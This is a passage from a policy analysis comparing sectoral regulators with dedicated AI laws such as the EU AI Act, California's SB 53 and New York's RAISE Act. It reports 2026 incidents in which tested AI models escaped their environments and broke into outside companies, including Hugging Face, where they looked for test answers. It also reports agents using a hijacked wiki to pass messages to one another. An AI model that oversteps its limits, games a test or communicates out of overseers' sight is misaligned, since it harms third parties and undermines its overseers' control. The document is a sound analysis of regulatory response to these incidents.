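| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

Most assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible impact, but only one gave any estimate of likelihood. None combined likelihood and impact into a measure of how serious a risk was. In total, the agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI.

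Failing to estimate likelihood matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an energy agency faces two risks. A faulty forecasting tool has a 10% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, while an AI-assisted attack on the grid has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 million a year from the tool and $10 million from the attack, so the attack deserves more attention. If the chance of the attack were 0.001%, its expected damage would fall to $100,000 and the tool would deserve more attention. An agency that records only the impact can't tell which risk to prioritize.

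Critics of the sectoral approach could read the table as evidence that agencies busy with their main work gave the exercise little attention. The short deadline and the lack of data are at least as plausible as explanations. Officials at CISA, which coordinated the exercise, said that there were few past cases to learn from. That is a fair reason for not estimating a probability precisely, but an agency could still have given a rough range and explained its reasoning.

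Another cause was the template that most agencies followed. It came from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and left out the steps that no agency completed: estimating likelihood, measuring the level of risk, and matching remedies to risks. Seventeen assessments from nine agencies might have provided some of the redundancy that Landau valued, but the shared template gave nearly all of them the same omission. The exercise had a coordinator, the usual remedy for divided responsibility, but the coordinator's department had written the template.

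The template's scope was narrow in another way. Its risk categories were attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design, all judged by harm to infrastructure. That suits an attack on a waterworks, but an agency could have completed all six steps correctly without considering whether a model might help someone start an epidemic, unless it treated this as a threat to the health sector.

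The department issued a better template in August 2024, before the GAO published its report, but the template still did not fully address likelihood. The department accepted the GAO's criticism and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, the month when the second round of assessments was due. In March 2025 another order led the department to pause its work under a separate memorandum on protecting infrastructure. The GAO still lists its recommendation as open, and in February 2026 the department's estimated completion date was 31 March 2027, two years after the date it had first promised.

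A president can stop a cross-cutting task more easily than an agency's statutory work, and this one went through only one full round before it lost its legal basis. This is a weakness of assigning AI risk by executive order. A statute would have protected the task better, whether Congress gave it to existing agencies or to a new one.

### Bank guidance that left out the newest AI

American bank regulators made the opposite choice to the Bank of England. For 15 years, they had advised banks on "model risk", the danger of relying on a faulty mathematical model to set prices or approve loans. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that advice. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies say the new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic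 AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The agencies also said they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, which they expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promised to ask banks soon for information about their use of AI.

The exclusion has a sensible reason. A bank can check a credit-scoring model by comparing its predictions with later defaults. No such simple check exists for an agent that reads emails and moves money, so guidance written for credit-scoring models could give false comfort about agents. But the exclusion left the fastest-changing systems without specific guidance. The Bank of England had addressed the same problem with principles that apply to any technology. Both regulators supervise banks alongside many other tasks, so the sectoral approach alone doesn't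 explain why they chose differently.

Regulators still supervised what the guidance did not cover. According to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI in June but were not yet being prescriptive. Anand and colleagues found that by October three top regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The questions suggest that the agencies understood the risk well enough to ask about it but weren't ready to tell banks what to do.

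Federal agencies excluded agentic AI, but state attorneys general called on Congress to do the opposite (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee warned that federal regulators had recently made it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally, which could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). If she is right, examiners may spot a danger and have the legal power to act, yet hesitate because of their own agency's policy, a problem that hiring AI specialists would not solve.

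On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, less than seven months after excluding these systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" in the title, a term it took from a recent executive order, but the framework covers ordinary bank business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Examiners may use it to ask what an AI agent can do without permission, who is accountable for the agent and how the bank would recover if the agent failed.

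Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. This principle is a better guide to risk inside a bank than the amount of computing used to train a model. It is little help in judging risk outside the bank, where the advanced model's other abilities might matter a great deal.

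The OCC also told examiners to consider how AI changes the risks they already examine, such as fraud, credit losses and operational failures, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. This is probably right for everyday problems, because a separate AI checklist could easily become a formality. But it also means that nobody has to add up the AI risks across a bank, let alone across the banking system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, so its effect will depend on how examiners use it.

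### What an auditor would need to count

These inquiries provide much better evidence about regulators' powers than about their staff and money. The £10 million for British regulators and the CMA's 80-person unit are among the few concrete figures, but both cover AI or technology in general, so they don't show how much effort went into addressing catastrophic harm.

A regulator could easily supply better figures by recording how much of its staff time on AI goes to catastrophic risks. Suppose Ofgem recorded 1,000 staff-days on AI in a year, including 30 on attacks that could black out a region. If a rise in billing complaints cut the 30 to five the next year while the total stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of dilution, which the total alone would not show. No published inquiry has compared figures like these over several years.

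Inquiries are also limited by the remit of the committee that holds them. The Treasury Committee questioned financial regulators about consumers and markets, and had little reason to ask the FCA about nerve agents. A health committee would similarly ask about scans and medical devices. If every regulator answers to a committee with the same specialism, parliamentary scrutiny can be thorough in each sector and still leave the AI model itself to whichever general committee takes an interest.

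The GAO avoided this problem by examining nine agencies at once, but it graded whether each assessment was complete, not whether it was correct. An agency that gave an unsupported 1% chance of disaster might have scored better than one that admitted it didn't know. The auditors also didn't check whether a power company or waterworks became safer as a result. They had no comparison group, because nobody has applied the same six steps to a dedicated AI body. Such a body might also have struggled to estimate likelihood in 90 days with so few past cases.

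## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of who responds

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The known damage was tiny compared with the catastrophes that SB 53 describes. But the break-ins were small, real examples of loss of control over AI, which is one of the catastrophic harms that worry critics and fits no familiar sector. They also allow a rare comparison, because existing regulators and the EU's dedicated AI Office had to decide how to respond to the same events.

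### Break-ins during testing

In July, OpenAI loosened the safeguards that normally make its models refuse to hack, so that it could measure how well they did it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models escaped their test environment and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had done it.

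OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, but in September it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had been too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

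A Meta model also got into another company's systems during testing, CNN reported in August, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in its own tests, across ten runs. On 4 August the institute disclosed that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately connected the model to it (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A public body that tests dangerous models can therefore cause the kind of incident it is supposed to warn about, and someone else would need to check its precautions.

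### Who noticed

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. A bank or power company in their position would have had nothing to tell its regulator, so a system that relied on regulated firms to report attacks would have missed these. Only the developer and its testing partner had records of them.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in but knew only that an AI agent was responsible. OpenAI (2026) reports that its security team had separately discovered unusual activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two teams made contact. A body that received reports from developers and victims might have linked the two discoveries sooner, though the companies did so within days.

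Chance also affects which regulator hears about an incident. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. If the company had been a British bank and had noticed, the FCA might have learned of the attack, but the attack would have looked like ordinary hacking. The next victim might have been a hospital, which has a different regulator.

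OpenAI had an earlier chance to prevent the break-in. One of its teams saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A report to an outside body in May, about six weeks before the models entered Hugging Face, might have prevented the attack if someone at that body had understood it and had the authority to stop the test. But according to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to report near misses.

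### Whether any law required a report

California's SB 53 was the obvious candidate. But it makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, which nobody has alleged, and its trigger for harm from a catastrophic risk requires far more damage. The remaining trigger covers models that deceive their developers. It would be hard to apply to Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, but that isn't necessarily deception. LawAI examined whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois and called the answer "far from clear".

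If an incident does qualify, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Even this dedicated law therefore relies on an existing body. Anthropic told the public about its first three incidents six days after finding them, well within the deadline. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search its records. Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and the company started looking only because a competitor had made an announcement.

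The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside this duty because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

OpenAI did file a European report about a different incident. Researchers had found that its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. The European Commission confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether the law gave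 the Commission early warning.

Britain had no mandatory incident reporting for frontier models. In their first public accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention reporting to a regulator in any country, although either company may have done so privately. Hugging Face did tell law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The European and American investigations

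The AI Office acted fairly quickly for a new enforcer. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. By 26 August the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak 2026, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

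The next steps took longer. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports from Euronews. The Commission asked frontier developers about the right subjects for anyone worried about loss of control, including their security, whether they test models in environments the models can't escape, outside evaluation, and how they monitor people's use of the models.

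On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Four months after getting its powers, the dedicated regulator had asked good questions but had not opened a formal case.

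In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was further along. Although it is an existing agency, it enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy, so it can investigate an AI developer without first finding a bank or hospital that uses the model. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026)). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

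This counts against the view that only a dedicated AI body can question the people who build models. It is weaker evidence that an existing agency responded quickly to the break-ins, because the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the first of them (Walker 2026, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The FTC also has to connect what it finds to consumer protection. If a company advertised its models as safe while it knew they were escaping from tests, the agency might have a good case. If the company made no such promise and the victim was another business, the connection would be harder to make, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

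The FTC's interest may also depend on who runs it. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A different chair might drop or expand the investigation without any change in the law. The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, AI companies signed a White House pledge to police themselves, on terms that Walker describes as similar to what they were already doing.

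Others in the United States used general law to take OpenAI to court. Walker reports that Florida's attorney general sought a temporary court order against the company, arguing that its safety precautions were too weak. A non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls that claim completely without merit.

Britain's AI Security Institute had the technical knowledge to understand the incidents, since it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. But it cannot compel a developer to answer questions. The police or the Information Commissioner's Office might investigate a break-in that exposed data about people in Britain, but neither is responsible for checking whether the next model would stay inside its test environment.

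Private evaluators got more access than the institute could have demanded. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI evaluator, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Anthropic says METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who can share confidential information. This could reveal more than a regulator's questionnaire. But METR can't fine anyone, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent.

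### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The Commission may have trouble proving a violation because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters didn't have escaping agents in mind. On this view, accidentally letting a model out doesn't count as putting it into service.

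Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an anonymous Commission official who read the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

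The comparison is intuitive, but it also shows what is wrong with this reading, because a country that worries about laboratory leaks inspects the laboratory before anything leaks. If the AI Office can act only after a model has affected the European market, it can't order a company to fix a test environment that nearly failed. It would also have no grounds to act if all the victims were outside Europe, which may be why it asked the companies whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

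People familiar with the planned investigations suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This broader argument would make the company answerable for its preparations as well as for the escape. It would also be harder to reconcile with an exemption for research.

The exemption may apply differently to the two models OpenAI named in the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. If Sol was already on the market at the time, the prototype, which did most of the work in the break-in, fits the exemption better. A law that takes effect at release can easily have the odd result of covering the weaker model but not the stronger one.

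If the lawyers are right, no regulator is responsible for loss of control during testing, even in the EU, which has the most complete AI-specific regime. Legislators could amend the Act, but they would have to decide which experiments to cover. A university that trains a small model probably doesn't need the same supervision as a company that tests whether its best model can hack.

### The request to pause cryptography research

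In December, an existing agency responded to an AI danger close to its mission. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the American government's own, so it has spent decades studying how codes fail and could recognise why new weaknesses in them might matter without an AI statute.

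But the NSA needed the companies' cooperation. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They replied on 5 December with a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. It announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The NSA had the expertise and the will to act, but it relied on a request, which the companies appear to have accepted only in part.

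The NSA's mission also gives it mixed motives. It may benefit from keeping a weakness secret so that it can read foreign messages, while the banks and hospitals that rely on the same code would prefer to fix it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies. A dedicated AI body might weigh these interests more neutrally, but it would probably have to ask the NSA whether the weaknesses were serious.

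The contrast with the break-ins fits Hung and colleagues' suggestion that officials pay more attention to risks in established fields. The NSA was already looking for such weaknesses in cryptography, but no US agency was looking for escaping AI agents, so the FTC approached them through consumer protection. But one example of each is weak evidence. The NSA also has far more money and technical staff than most regulators, and might have reacted quickly to anything that threatened the government's secrets.

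### Too few incidents to estimate a failure rate

These cases can reveal a missing duty, because one incident is enough to show that nobody had to report it. They are much less useful for estimating how often each kind of regulator fails. A regulator that normally mishandles a quarter of incidents would still handle four in a row well about 32% of the time, and even one that mishandles half would do so about 6% of the time.

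The incidents are also not fully independent. All four of Anthropic's happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the first three came to light because of OpenAI's announcement. The speed of the responses is hard to compare too, because the AI Office's enforcement powers were new and the FTC had already begun its investigation.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents there were. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents, according to Walker. Most may prove trivial, but if even 1% of 20,000 were serious, that would be 200, far more than the handful that regulators are known to have asked about. In a broader search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as its four, which is a little reassuring. To calculate how many incidents each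 system missed, we would need the other developers to publish similar searches and regulators to say which incidents they already knew about.

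## The record of dedicated AI regimes

Critics of the sectoral approach usually assume that a law written for AI would handle catastrophic harm better. By December 2026 the EU, California and South Korea had such laws in force, and New York had passed one. It is too early to tell whether these laws prevent disasters, but we can already check which harms they cover and who enforces them. The EU has also published enough about its AI Office to compare it with an ordinary regulator.

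### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act mostly identifies by training compute, have four more. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must:

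- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something dangerous
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The article names no particular catastrophe, but the Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers following the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

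Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer would have two days to tell the AI Office if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power company's network, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California usually allows 15 days.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Commission that it meets its Article 55 duties in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed by late July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

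One weakness of the testing duty is that a company can be the main examiner of its own model, since the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows adversarial tests to be internal or carried out by independent outsiders. Wang and colleagues raise the deeper problem that nobody quite knows what a good test of a general-purpose model would be. Unlike a credit-scoring tool, such a model has no single task to check it against, and its benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how it performs in real use. The problem is smaller for catastrophic risks than for general quality, since whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is at least a definite question. But a reassuring laboratory result still might not hold for a patient attacker with other tools.

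### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the office can also order a provider to take a model off the market. British regulators have no comparable set of powers over developers.

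The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The tool could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw models reaching the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An employee worried about such a test could now tell a regulator, though lawyers disagree about whether the regulator could act before the model escaped.

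The AI Office was created for AI, but it still has several tasks. In July it had 145 staff. An official told Soares that 38 of them worked in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. About half the staff worked in other teams, on subjects including robotics research, innovation policy and AI in healthcare.

The office has also been taking on more duties. It enforces labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, and it handles public complaints about the systems it supervises. The multitask model predicts that easily counted work, such as handling complaints about missing labels, will draw effort away from studying whether a model could escape its developer's control. A separate safety team reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since managers can move people between teams. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI,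 a non-profit, urged the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as one place to start, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

### High-risk uses left to existing authorities

Below the model layer, the AI Act relies heavily on the sectoral approach. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, lending and medical devices, and leaves most of the enforcement to national authorities. Governments may choose which bodies to use. According to the Future of Life Institute's tracker of national plans, Finland chose existing ones, including its energy, medicines and transport agencies, and Ireland named 15. Spain created an AI agency, and Poland's government has proposed a new commission. A Finnish and a British power company may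 therefore both deal mainly with an energy regulator, but only the Finnish regulator will have a dedicated AI law to enforce.

The Act required every country to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin (2026) reports in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. By 17 June, nine countries had designated both required kinds of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none. All 27 had by then identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights, probably because that mostly meant sending the Commission a list, whereas naming the other authorities often required new national legislation.

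These delays are evidence that a dedicated law doesn't quickly make clear who is responsible for what. They matter less for catastrophic harm, because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models and doesn't have to wait for ministries in Austria or Greece. But a Greek company harmed by a faulty high-risk system might not have known whom to contact.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

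In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The amendment postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in products to 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the AI Office gained its enforcement powers as planned.

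The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, such as a chatbot from OpenAI built on OpenAI's own model. The office also took over AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. But CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for products under sectoral law, some high-risk uses, law enforcement, the courts and financial institutions. EU legislators were centralising supervision of the companies that build models while keeping sectoral supervision in many of the settings where people use them.

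Another change concerns "safety components", a category that determines whether some systems count as high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software intended solely to improve efficiency doesn't qualify. This is sensible for a tool that orders office supplies, but a power company's maintenance planner is harder to classify. Its developer may have wanted only to save money on repairs, but a bad plan could leave a failing transformer in service. As with Oxitec's mosquitoes, a company's stated purpose can determine which rules apply.

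### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower than the EU's act. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. It doesn't require a licence or let the state block a release.

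SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU's act does. It requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of this risk to California's emergency services office. This provision is useful because the 2026 break-ins all began in tests. Its value depends on whether anyone in the office can recognise a poor assessment, and the office spends most of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes.

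California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, much less than the €600 million in the European example. Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies are complying, because the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and the emergency services office doesn't have to start publishing annual anonymised summaries until 2027. A lack of public reports could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies reported incidents confidentially, or that they failed to report them.

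New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It closely follows SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office to oversee large developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The act thus combines the two approaches, using an existing regulator to help carry out a law aimed at catastrophic harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

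Both states define their subject so narrowly that officials working under these laws can't easily shift their attention to lending or copyright, which is an advantage over a broad mandate. But the emergency services office and the financial department also have other work, so the laws' narrow focus doesn't guarantee a fixed number of staff for AI.

### South Korea's broader law

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding but does not focus on catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues coded it as naming no catastrophic category of risk. Much of the act is about promoting the industry, and its rules on "high-impact" AI cover uses such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loans, which are mostly fields where sector regulators already work.

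Korea's act requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and that general duty could cover help with weapons or loss of control. A Korean official might well be able to use it to ask about pathogens. But the act doesn't require anyone to ask, whereas a company following the EU's Code has to consider biological threats every time. The duty also applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues found no Korean developer above that level in July 2026, so for now it would apply only to foreign companies, if any.

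The science ministry both administers the act and promotes Korean AI. Investigators criticised the American offshore drilling regulator for the same mix of roles. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A well-run sector regulator with power over licences could easily be a stronger deterrent.

### Slow laws and scarce expertise

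The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later. Existing regulators can act much faster, as British financial authorities did with their May 2026 statement on frontier AI. But new AI laws can also move faster than the EU's. California's legislature passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction, and about a year and a half after the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Narrow laws with few duties seem easier to pass, although two examples can't establish that.

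Slow drafting is a particular problem when a law contains a technical threshold. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that new training methods and more efficient computing had undermined the EU's compute test before the Act was properly implemented. A developer might build a model with a dangerous capability using less compute than legislators expected. The Commission can designate such a model individually, which helps if it learns about the model in time.

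The objection about expertise weakened over the course of 2026. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described important vacancies, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. But the office had already recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has since appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as scientific adviser. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

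If forty people divided their time equally among eight leading developers, each company would get five, who would have to cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for the whole office, which depend on the 2027 budget. A sector regulator would probably find it even harder to assemble a team like this, since it would also need experts in its own field. The best argument for one dedicated office may be that there aren't enough specialists for 20 regulators to each have their own.

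### Pressure from governments and companies

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay a high price. A commissioner deciding whether to fine OpenAI would have reason to consider tariffs as well as the evidence. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

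But the law that provoked the threat was not an AI law. A competition authority or data protection regulator that took on the same companies could expect similar treatment, so the pressure comes from regulating powerful American firms at all. The Commission announced the Google fine despite years of complaints from Washington. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its AI rules, although critics in Europe were already complaining about the pace and the resources. A fine against a frontier developer would be better evidence of enforcement than her promise.

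A dedicated law also gives industry a single target for its lobbying. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. The changes agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Lobbying may not have caused every change, because the governor also wanted to match California's law, but the final act is much closer to what companies were prepared to accept.

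Companies influence existing regulators too. American water utilities helped defeat the EPA's cybersecurity checks with a lawsuit against a single memorandum. A statute is harder to adopt than a memorandum, but also harder to remove. Reformers have little evidence yet on whether starting with a weak AI law makes it easier to pass a strong one later than starting with none.

### Two supervisors for one bank

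When the EU agreed the AI Act, some people in finance expected regulators to fight over jurisdiction. The European Central Bank already oversaw banks' use of AI as part of its supervision of model risk, and the Act would create new authorities for the same technology (*Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*). Two inspectors could ask a bank for different documents about the same lending tool.

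Legislators dealt with much of the overlap between regulators by letting financial supervisors oversee the high-risk AI systems of the firms they regulate, and the Omnibus kept that arrangement. The AI Office can then examine the underlying model while a bank's supervisor examines its loans, so having two regulators doesn't necessarily duplicate work.

Sharing information between regulators is harder. If the AI Office finds that a model sometimes ignores instructions, every bank supervisor whose firms use it would want to know. The Omnibus restricts the use of information in a related area. When a company falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Such limits protect companies from open-ended searches for violations, but they could leave two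 teams of officials, even within the Commission, each knowing only part of the same problem.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Focusing on catastrophic harms could also dilute attention to other harms. A government that concentrates its money and best staff on engineered pandemics might neglect people whom a faulty system denies a job or a benefit. Hacker and colleagues accept regulating systemic risk but think the AI Act defines it too narrowly by tying it to the most advanced models. In their view, discrimination or false information can also become systemic if many institutions depend on the same flawed model, whether or not it is at the frontier. A small AI system embedded in critical infrastructure might be more dangerous than a huge one that few people use.

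A program that controls a power grid could cause a catastrophic blackout even if training it took far fewer than 10^25 operations, and an energy regulator is more likely than the AI Office to notice the risk. A regime built around frontier models therefore needs sector regulators to cover such risks.

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on time, while those on high-risk systems, which cover hiring and credit, fell 16 months behind. This gives some initial support to the worry about present harms, but the stated cause of the delay was missing standards and authorities, and there is no sign that the AI Office took staff from that work to study pathogens. The amendment that delayed the high-risk rules also added protection against another present harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their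 consent.

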